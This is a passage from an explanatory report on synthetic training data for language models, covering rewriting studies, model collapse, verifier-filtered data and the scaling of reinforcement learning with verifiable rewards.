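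Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) come to a more optimistic conclusion in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They looked for the share of rewritten text that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, including the compute used for rewriting. Their rewriter turned each document into a table, an FAQ, a tutorial or a mathematical explanation.

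In their first experiments, original text was plentiful. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, close to the 30% that Kang and colleagues had found. To test the formula, the team trained a model with 22 billion parameters, using 33 times as much compute as any model used to derive it. The model's loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. It also did better than models of the same size trained on 0%, 50% or 100% rewritten text.

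Training the 22-billion-parameter model took about a tenth of the compute used to train its rewriter, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Yet the larger model predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 test sources. Its average error was still slightly higher, at 0.983 bits per byte of text compared with 0.972, but well below the 1.061 that the same model reached when trained on original text alone. A rewriter's ability therefore does not strictly limit the models that learn from its output.

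### Why the two studies disagree

Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against the projected failure at 7 billion parameters. But the experiments differ in several ways, and the large model was not a direct test of what happens when text runs out.

| | Qin and colleagues | Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | Roberts and colleagues, fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
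| Largest model | 600 million parameters | 22 billion | 3 billion |
| Original text | fixed amounts, up to 30 billion tokens | more than the model needs | 5 billion tokens |
| Rewriter | SmolLM2 | SmolLM2 | a model trained on the same 5 billion tokens |
| Includes the cost of rewriting | no | yes | yes |
| Text used for testing | unseen pages from the training collection | 16 other sources | 16 other sources |

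Qin and colleagues asked how much rewritten pages could add when no more fresh ones were available, whereas the question with plentiful text was whether rewritten pages could usefully replace some fresh ones. Their formula also never values a rewritten token above a fresh one, so it could not have predicted that replacing fresh text would help.

The choice of test explains part of the gap. Unseen pages from the training collection are more like fresh training text than like the tables and FAQs that rewriting produces, so testing on them puts rewriting at a disadvantage. The 16 other sources include programming code, which was scarce in the original training text. SmolLM2 was trained on large collections of code and mathematics, so its rewrites could include some of that knowledge.

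The results by source fit this explanation. Rewritten text reduced the error on code from 1.106 to 0.694, while the error on Wikipedia articles fell only from 0.726 to 0.716. Code alone accounts for about a third of the average improvement across the 16 sources. In separate tests of code and mathematics, the best share of rewritten text reached 100%, probably because SmolLM2 contained much more information about these subjects than the original pages did.

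The large model also had unusually little text for its size. Judging by its compute budget, it was trained on about 75 billion tokens, or 3.4 per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. According to Qin and colleagues, rewriting is most useful when a model has few tokens per parameter. So the result shows that rewriting can help a 22-billion-parameter model, but not that it would help one trained on as much text as frontier models.

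Counting the compute used for rewriting makes rewriting look less attractive, so differences in how that compute is counted do not explain the disagreement. Counting it does help explain why the best share rises with compute in the first set of experiments. SmolLM2 stays the same size while the models that learn from it grow, so rewriting uses a smaller part of the total compute.

### The experiment with a fixed 5 billion tokens

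A frontier developer cannot rely on an outside model that knows much more than its own. The second set of experiments by Roberts and colleagues is therefore more relevant to the 2030s, although the models were much smaller.

The team set aside 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model size, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text. A newly trained model does not follow instructions well, so they gave the rewriter 1,000 sample rewrites from GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These samples contained 7 million tokens, equal to about 0.14% of the web text, so they could have added only a little outside knowledge.

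Each rewriter then rewrote the 5 billion tokens. The team trained new models on different mixtures of original and rewritten text, using 3 to 24 times the compute of a single pass over the original.

Models trained only on repeats of the original text began to get worse after about three passes. At every size, the best mixture with rewritten text reached a lower loss than the best model without it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. The share probably grew because repeating the original pages too often makes the model worse. The rewriter was as large as this model, so the compute needed for rewriting did not fall relative to training.

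Mixtures that included rewritten text did better in mathematics and code at every compute budget, but on general question-answering tests, original text alone did best until the budget was more than enough for six passes.

These results are encouraging because the rewritten pages contained almost no new information. They are consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from text written by another model trained on the same data. Together, these findings suggest that ordinary training doesn't use all the information in a text.

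These results do not show that rewriting overcomes the data wall. The loss of the best 3-billion-parameter model fell by less than 0.5% between the two largest budgets, so returns were already small. The models trained without rewritten text also began overfitting sooner than some of Kim and colleagues' models with strong weight decay, which kept improving for 8 or 16 passes over much less text. Rewriting might therefore have had a smaller advantage if the original text had been repeated using a better method.

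The experiment also does not settle the effect of model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than two unique tokens per parameter, and at that ratio, even by Qin and colleagues' formula, rewriting could add almost four times the original text. A convincing test would need a far larger model, a fixed supply of text and a rewriter trained only on that supply.

When Roberts and colleagues repeated part of their study with another filtered collection, rewriting still helped, but by less. They suggest that rewriting helps less when the original text is good. Frontier developers probably use more carefully selected text than either collection contains, so they may see smaller gains.

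### What rewriting costs

Roberts and colleagues estimate the total compute for training with rewritten text as:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × s × D

The first term is the usual compute for training the new model. In the second, N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter and s is the share of training tokens that are rewritten. For each of those tokens, the rewriter uses two operations per parameter to read the source and two more to write the new version.

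If the rewriter is as large as the new model and half the training text is rewritten, the second part of the formula is 4 × N × ½ × D, or 2ND. The total rises from 6ND to 8ND, an increase of one third. Rewriting 30% of the text increases the total by 20%, and rewriting all of it increases the total by 67%.

A one-third increase in compute takes less than three months while compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but about ten months at 1.4-fold a year.

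Small rewriters need much less compute. In the 22-billion-parameter experiment, rewriting took less than 2% of the compute. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter producing half the text for a 640-billion-parameter model would add only about 0.4%. Developers can also reuse rewritten text for several models. The compute needed for rewriting therefore depends heavily on whether Kang and colleagues are right that larger rewriters bring little benefit.

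The reported speed-up shrinks once it includes the compute used for rewriting. When a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites a third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter model, rewriting takes about one and a half times as much compute as training. If the developer uses the rewritten text only once, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times falls to roughly 2 to 4 times. That would still help with a shortage of compute as well as text, if the gain holds for larger models and better original text.

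The formula may underestimate the chip time needed for rewriting. It assumes that writing a token uses chips as efficiently as reading one, but a model writes one token at a time, and the chips may spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Processing many documents at once reduces this problem. The formula also leaves out the chip time needed to train the rewriter.

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that step-by-step generation would double the compute for a training run, adding three times as much extra compute as in the example with half the text rewritten. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, this doubling would use up about two years of growth.

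## Does training on model-written text make models worse?

Models get worse when each one learns only from text that the previous model wrote, a problem called model collapse. The harm is much smaller, and sometimes disappears, when developers keep the original human text, filter what the models write, or add information the models did not already have. The best-known experiment included almost none of these measures, so it is weak evidence about frontier training.

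### How errors build up

Suppose a developer trains a model on human text, has it write a dataset of the same size, trains a second model on that dataset alone, and repeats the process with each new model. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error in this loop. The main one is chance, because any finite dataset leaves out some rare words and facts, which the next model then cannot learn. A model may also be too simple to represent its data exactly, or training may fail to find the best parameters. Each generation inherits the errors of the last and adds its own. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original human text.

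Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens to a model that learns only how often each word appears. A word that occurs λ times in the original text has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. The table uses a more exact version of their formula.

| Occurrences in the original text | Chance of surviving 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
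|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A lost word never returns, because no later model sees it.

A normal distribution, or bell curve, narrows in a similar way when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The first curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each round, 100 numbers are drawn from the current curve, and their mean and standard deviation define the next one. Each sample is, by chance, slightly wider or narrower than the curve it came from. The errors in the variance average out to zero in any one round, but they multiply over successive rounds, so a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original variance.

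For samples of n numbers, the typical standard deviation after k rounds is about e^(−k/2n). With n = 100, it is 0.95 after 10 rounds, 0.61 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 1,000. The mean also drifts randomly, by about 0.1 in the first round. With 1,000 numbers in each sample, the same narrowing takes ten times as many rounds.

Suresh and his co-authors think collapse could be very slow because real datasets are enormous. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that in the word-frequency model, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, the point at which only one word is left. But rare material can disappear much sooner. In the table, a word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the dataset is.

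### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They took the already trained model and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations.

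When the team kept no original text, the models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34 (lower is better). Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance worsened only slightly. That version made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

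The way the team generated text probably made matters worse. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones, and they didn't filter the results.

The damage also had a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is a serious loss, but the later models had still learned part of the task.

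### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replaces old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The loss rose from round to round when this collection replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when the team added it to all the earlier data.

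To test whether the growing size of the accumulated datasets explained the result, the team also tried replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic datasets. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Choosing more probable words when generating the stories sped up the decline, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

They then analysed a much simpler model, linear regression, in which they could calculate the error exactly. Let c be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. After n rounds, the error is:

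Replacing data: c × n

Accumulating data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds about 1.64. The data from round i makes up only 1/i of the collection when it arrives, so it adds c/i² to the squared error. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation.

Accumulation prevents a runaway decline, but in this model it doesn't relieve a shortage of data. After ten rounds, the collection is ten times its original size. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of c, but the synthetic data raised it by half. The language models did somewhat better, since their loss sometimes fell.

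Keeping the original data did not fully protect every kind of model. In a test with photographs of faces, error still rose slowly. The generated faces varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

Such a result counts as collapse under some definitions but not others, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that collapse was avoidable, since error had stopped increasing.

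Later work has mostly supported keeping real data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that numerous studies found bounded error when developers added to the original data instead of discarding it. By October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described this as the standard remedy. It is less clear how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough, but once a developer has run out of human text, adding synthetic text lowers that share.

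### Can a small synthetic share stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data is not a complete cure. They studied regression on a mixture in which the synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong relationship. When the dataset is large, their result simplifies to:

Error = ordinary error + p² × m

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and m is the error that would remain after training on unlimited synthetic data alone. More data reduces the ordinary error towards zero, but the second term stays the same as long as p and m do, so the scaling law flattens.

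Under the formula, any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops progress. The paper became known for the claim that a share of 1% can be enough, and *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, puts the figure at 0.1%, but neither figure is a threshold. The size of the share matters because it determines how soon progress stops. With a share of 1%, the error levels off at 0.01% of m, which a developer might never notice. With 30%, it levels off at 9% of m.

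This is compatible with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, because an error can stay bounded across generations and still not fall as the dataset grows. For a developer facing the data wall, whether the error falls with more data matters more than whether it stays bounded. If the supply of human text is fixed and synthetic text keeps growing, p approaches 1 and the error approaches m.

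The theory depends on two assumptions that developers can try to break. The first is that m is fixed, although better generators and filters should reduce it. The second is that the synthetic data is a flawed copy of the test data, with no useful knowledge of its own. Dohmatob and colleagues report supporting experiments with GPT-2 models trained on simple stories. They also find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although beyond a certain size the effect may reverse.

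Kang and colleagues ran much larger tests, in which rewritten pages helped but textbook-style text often did harm. These tests cover only one round of training and cannot rule out a plateau at larger scales, but they show that synthetic text can be useful well before any plateau appears.

### Filtering what the models write

In the simplest loops, every output, including mistakes, goes into the next dataset. A developer can instead use a verifier to reject bad outputs. If the verifier is a program that runs code or checks a proof, its results contain information that did not come from the model. For example, a developer can run tests to find out which of the model's ten solutions works, even if the model could not have identified it.

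*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that filtering shifts the problem to the verifier, because over many rounds the training data comes to reflect the verifier's judgments, including its mistaken ones. If ε is the gap between those judgments and the truth, the paper shows that the resulting loss of performance is at most C × √(2ε), where C is the largest possible reward. With a gap of 0.02, the loss could be up to 20% of that reward. To halve the limit, a developer must reduce the gap to a quarter of its size.

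Filtering with an imperfect verifier is still much better than training repeatedly on unfiltered model output, because a developer can measure the verifier's errors on separate test cases and correct them. These errors also explain why filtering works best where correctness is easy to define. A model that judges essays may prefer a familiar style, and repeated filtering would then remove unusual writing, which unfiltered training also tends to lose.

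Filtering for correct answers does not guarantee variety either. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate which skills a model has mastered, instead of relying on its overall score. It compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after further training on accumulated synthetic data, using school mathematics problems. According to the paper, small shifts in these skills can add up over repeated rounds and erode the rarer ones. An average score could hide such a loss for some time.

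### Can a model create information?

A model cannot work out facts about the world that its data neither contains nor implies. If no document records how much rain fell on a village on a given day, a model cannot find out by writing more weather reports about the village, because the figure has to come from a measurement, such as a rain gauge reading.

Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

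I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

W is the state of the world, X is the human text, Y is the synthetic text made from it, and I measures how much information one of them contains about another. Synthetic text made only from X therefore can't contain more information about the world than X does. If the rewriting model was trained on other data, X must include that data too, which is why a small developer can gain knowledge from a larger company's model.

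The inequality is correct, but it assumes the learner has unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the game-playing system AlphaZero to show why this matters. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess already imply everything it learned, so in the strict sense its games contained no new information. But no person or computer can see good strategy just by reading the rules, and AlphaZero needed thousands of hours of chip time to learn it.

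The paper proposes a measure, called epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited compute can learn from data. Epiplexity is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, where the total counts both the program and everything it fails to predict. The part it fails to predict looks like noise to that learner.

To test the idea, the researchers generated data from rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. Each dataset used a fixed rule that updated every cell 48 times, based on its own state and its neighbours'. The researchers then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models quickly learned a simple pattern and had nothing left to learn. With another, the result was so chaotic that they made no progress. With a third, they kept improving as they used more compute. All three datasets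 took about the same amount of compute to produce, so spending compute on synthetic data does not by itself make the data useful.

Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. Models that saw the final position first had to infer how the players had reached it. With enough compute, these models learned more structure, although their predictions were less accurate. This may help explain why rewriting a document as questions and answers can improve a model without adding facts. The researchers caution that a model may learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with a particular task.

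Computation can add the most to existing data in subjects such as mathematics, programming and games, where known rules imply many results that nobody has worked out. A model may also find a new connection between two published experiments, but it cannot replace an experiment whose outcome depends on something nobody has measured.

Outside information can keep a model stable even if it arrives only through other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic data and remain stable if all the models that supply it, directly or through others, receive information from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that have no such source.

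### How closely do the tests resemble laboratory practice?

Frontier developers keep their human text from one model to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues describe more realistic conditions, in which compute and datasets grow, filtering improves, and synthetic text accumulates alongside real text while the real share falls. They expect no catastrophic decline under these conditions, but they expect models to lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much. They also think scaling laws may change. Schaeffer and one of his co-authors also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

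By this standard, the first version of the *Nature* experiment is the least realistic, since it discarded all the original text and filtered nothing. The accumulation experiments are more realistic, but they used tiny models, and their "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tests that mix rewritten and natural text at larger scale are the most relevant to pretraining. None of the published experiments includes a long series of large models, each of which writes carefully filtered data for the next, with separate tests of rare knowledge after every round.

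A mixture of sources may help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) starts from the *Nature* design but uses several different models and, as its title states, variety among them reduces the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. A company that trains only on its own models' output would be less protected.

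Large developers have another advantage because they already hold web pages collected before chatbots became common. They can train every new model on that archive, so older knowledge need not disappear. But the archive contains nothing about later events, and new human writing is now mixed with machine-written pages. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that this mixing would favour companies that started collecting early and make records of genuine human activity more valuable.

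The archive is also small for languages with little written material. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that generated text can easily overwhelm these collections. Automatic filters could add to the damage by mistaking unusual human-written text for machine output and removing it. A frontier model's average loss could therefore keep improving while the model gets worse at some smaller languages.

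## Can models make new training data by solving problems that can be checked?

Models can make useful training data wherever a verifier can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which mostly means in mathematics and programming. The supply of this data depends much more on compute and good problems than on how much people have written. Researchers still disagree about how much new ability training on this data adds. There is little evidence that it helps in subjects where answers are hard to check.

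### Why checking is easier than solving

Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the factors of 8,051 may take more than 20 divisions. Many other problems are also easier to check than to solve. A proof checker can verify a proof it could never have found, and a set of tests can check in seconds a program that took a day to write. A developer can therefore use compute to produce training data. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, it needs 50 attempts on average to produce a correct solution, which the proof checker or tests can then identify.

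Fixing a bug in a program is a standard task of this kind, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI. Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for the wrong number of nights when a stay includes 29 February. The model receives the code, a description of the bug, and tools to edit and run files. It makes eight separate attempts. The verifier runs a set of tests on each edited copy and awards 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

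Suppose three of the eight attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.375. A common training method weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, which gives +0.625 to each passing attempt and −0.375 to each failing one. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If six attempts pass when the model returns to the task later, each success gets a weight of only +0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

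This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers can also save the accepted attempts and train other models on them as ordinary text. Barber and Denain report that developers do both, though reinforcement learning remains the main use.

### From board games to proofs

The approach is older than language models. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, searched through possible continuations before each move. Training then moved the network's first guess closer to the move the search rated highest, and its evaluation of the position closer to the final result. The improved network then made the next search better. The rules of chess determined who had won, so the verifier was never wrong.

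Self-play had two further advantages. The opponent was always about as strong as the player, so the result stayed uncertain and informative. Even a player that moves at random also wins some games, whereas a program made of random characters almost never passes a test. Language models therefore need pretraining on human text before they can learn from a verifier.

In 2024, Google DeepMind applied the method to mathematics with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton write in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal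 score.

### Does the training add new ability?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, the gains will end once it is reliable at them. Further progress would then need better pretraining, which would again be limited by the shortage of text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% when k is 1 and 92% when k is 256.

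One study compared five base models, meaning models straight from pretraining, with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. It tested them mainly on six sets of mathematics problems, but also on programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

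Lucky guesses probably do not explain the result. The team read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25. Base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have written those solutions themselves.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but also make it lose some others. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what a model could solve, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Even if they are right, there is still much to gain, because with all six training methods they compared, the trained model scored more than 40 points lower in one attempt than the base model did with 256.

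*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model but explains it differently.

| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After a standard method | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
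| After training focused on rarely solved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

If a model solves a problem about once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem cannot raise the 256-attempt score, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox (2025)* describes a related effect, in which learning to solve some problems makes success on others less likely. The third row shows that developers can avoid much of this loss, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to two or three problems.

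Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the total still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A few of the newly solvable problems may have been within the base model's ability already, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But when the team trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

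### Results beyond the base model

Longer training is another possible answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The model learned solution strategies that its base model lacked. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it again.

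Chen and colleagues saw the opposite. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over their training problems, the one-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training is therefore not enough by itself to raise the 256-attempt score. ProRL used a mix of reasoning tasks and several techniques to keep training stable and the model's attempts varied, whereas Chen and colleagues reused about 7,500 mathematics problems.

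The clearest case of new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapted an old computer game into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In the game, players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of them in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because no attempt earned a reward.

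The team then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to learn, but it still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles completely. After the team switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries? (2025)* reports a similar result with mazes. Before training, a model that reads images and text never solved mazes of five or more steps in up to 512 attempts. Training extended its range from two steps to about six.

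These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues' finding may still hold for standard methods in familiar subjects. *The Invisible Leash (2025)* mentions the argument that base models are already good at ordinary mathematics, so reinforcement learning has more room to improve them in other subjects. This argument fits both sets of results.

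Frontier models provide evidence at a larger scale, but it is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier ones could not do with any amount of thinking time, including many of METR's. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains in OpenAI's flagship models came from later stages of training.

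Models' recent work on open problems in mathematics also goes beyond copying, since nobody had written down the answers. But the model that Pachocki credits with groundbreaking results on these problems had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### How performance rises with compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure the returns, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. For a fixed model and set of problems, the results follow an S-shaped curve:

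R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out of training, R₀ is that rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best method. At that value, twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94%, and eight times gives 98%.

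A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the second half closely. Developers can therefore tell early whether a run is worth finishing.

Several changes can raise the ceiling. In an earlier test, one fix to numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, which was also the ceiling for the best method in the main comparison. Letting the model reason at greater length raised it too, as did using a larger model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the base model, so a shortage of text that holds back the base model would probably lower the ceiling as well.

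These experiments repeatedly used the same set of about 53,000 problems, so they cannot show how far a steady supply of new problems would raise the ceiling. That question is more important for the 2030s.

Researchers have found steadier returns in video games, where a program can generate endless new situations. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two games and compared them with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times as much compute as its opponent would win about 80% of the time.

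Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a similar regularity for AlphaZero, but they doubt that every environment has one. In one of their own games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. The agents in all this work were also not language models.

### How little a long attempt teaches

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn from per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (RL). For most of pretraining, each new token provides about 3 bits of information that the model could not predict. In RL, a verdict of right or wrong provides at most 1 bit, and only at the end of an attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 bits per token for an attempt of a million tokens, as on the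 hardest tasks.

Most verdicts carry even less than a full bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a verdict is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An attempt gives an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because failure is then expected. Dwarkesh Podcast describes learning per unit of compute as the number of attempts per unit of compute multiplied by the information from each attempt. Both factors are low for most of this kind of training.

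Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than other information. A verdict on a task is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty web comment rarely matters. Partial credit can also add information, as it did in the factory puzzles.

Longer tasks may also need a constant factor more compute, while each further multiple of compute helps as much as it does on shorter tasks. According to *Elastic Horizon (2026)*, a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues found that task length changed the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent.

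Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord infers that reinforcement learning must be increased tenfold twice to match the gain from one tenfold increase in thinking time. Other estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time. He concludes that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

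The millionfold estimate deserves little confidence. Epoch AI calls the data behind it thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and methods have probably improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best method's score climbed more than twice as steeply as an older method's.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning can grow without adding much to total training compute only while it is a small part of training, and his argument does not depend on that figure. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Growth of that size would take about 16 months if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but about five years if it grows 1.4-fold.

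### Where the problems come from

Developers constantly need new problems because a model soon masters the old ones. Each task consists of an instruction and a verifier, and runs inside an environment that determines which actions the model can take and what effects they have. Barber and Denain describe environments that copy Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal. A model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Office work of this kind is a growing part of the market.

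The difficulty of the problems has to match the model's ability. Several interviewees wanted problems that the model solves in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a problem when the success rate reaches about 70%. A set of problems that suits this year's model will therefore be too easy for a much better one.

Models can write some of the problems themselves. Sun and colleagues started with five to seven programming problems for each of several algorithms, had a model change the story around them, and kept a new version only if a simple but slow solution passed all its tests. For database questions, they had a model write a query first, ran it on the database to get the true result, and then had a model write a question that the query answered.

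A 2025 system called Absolute Zero uses no outside problems. One language model invents short programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it might have to predict a program's output for a given input, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs the code to check the answer. The model gets the largest reward for inventing puzzles that it solves only occasionally, and none for those it always or never solves.

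This resembles AlphaZero playing against an evenly matched opponent. The team reported better results on standard mathematics and programming tests, but the model had already learned from human text in pretraining, and it could create only puzzles that Python can check.

### What the problems cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees and a report they cite gave these prices.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
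| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
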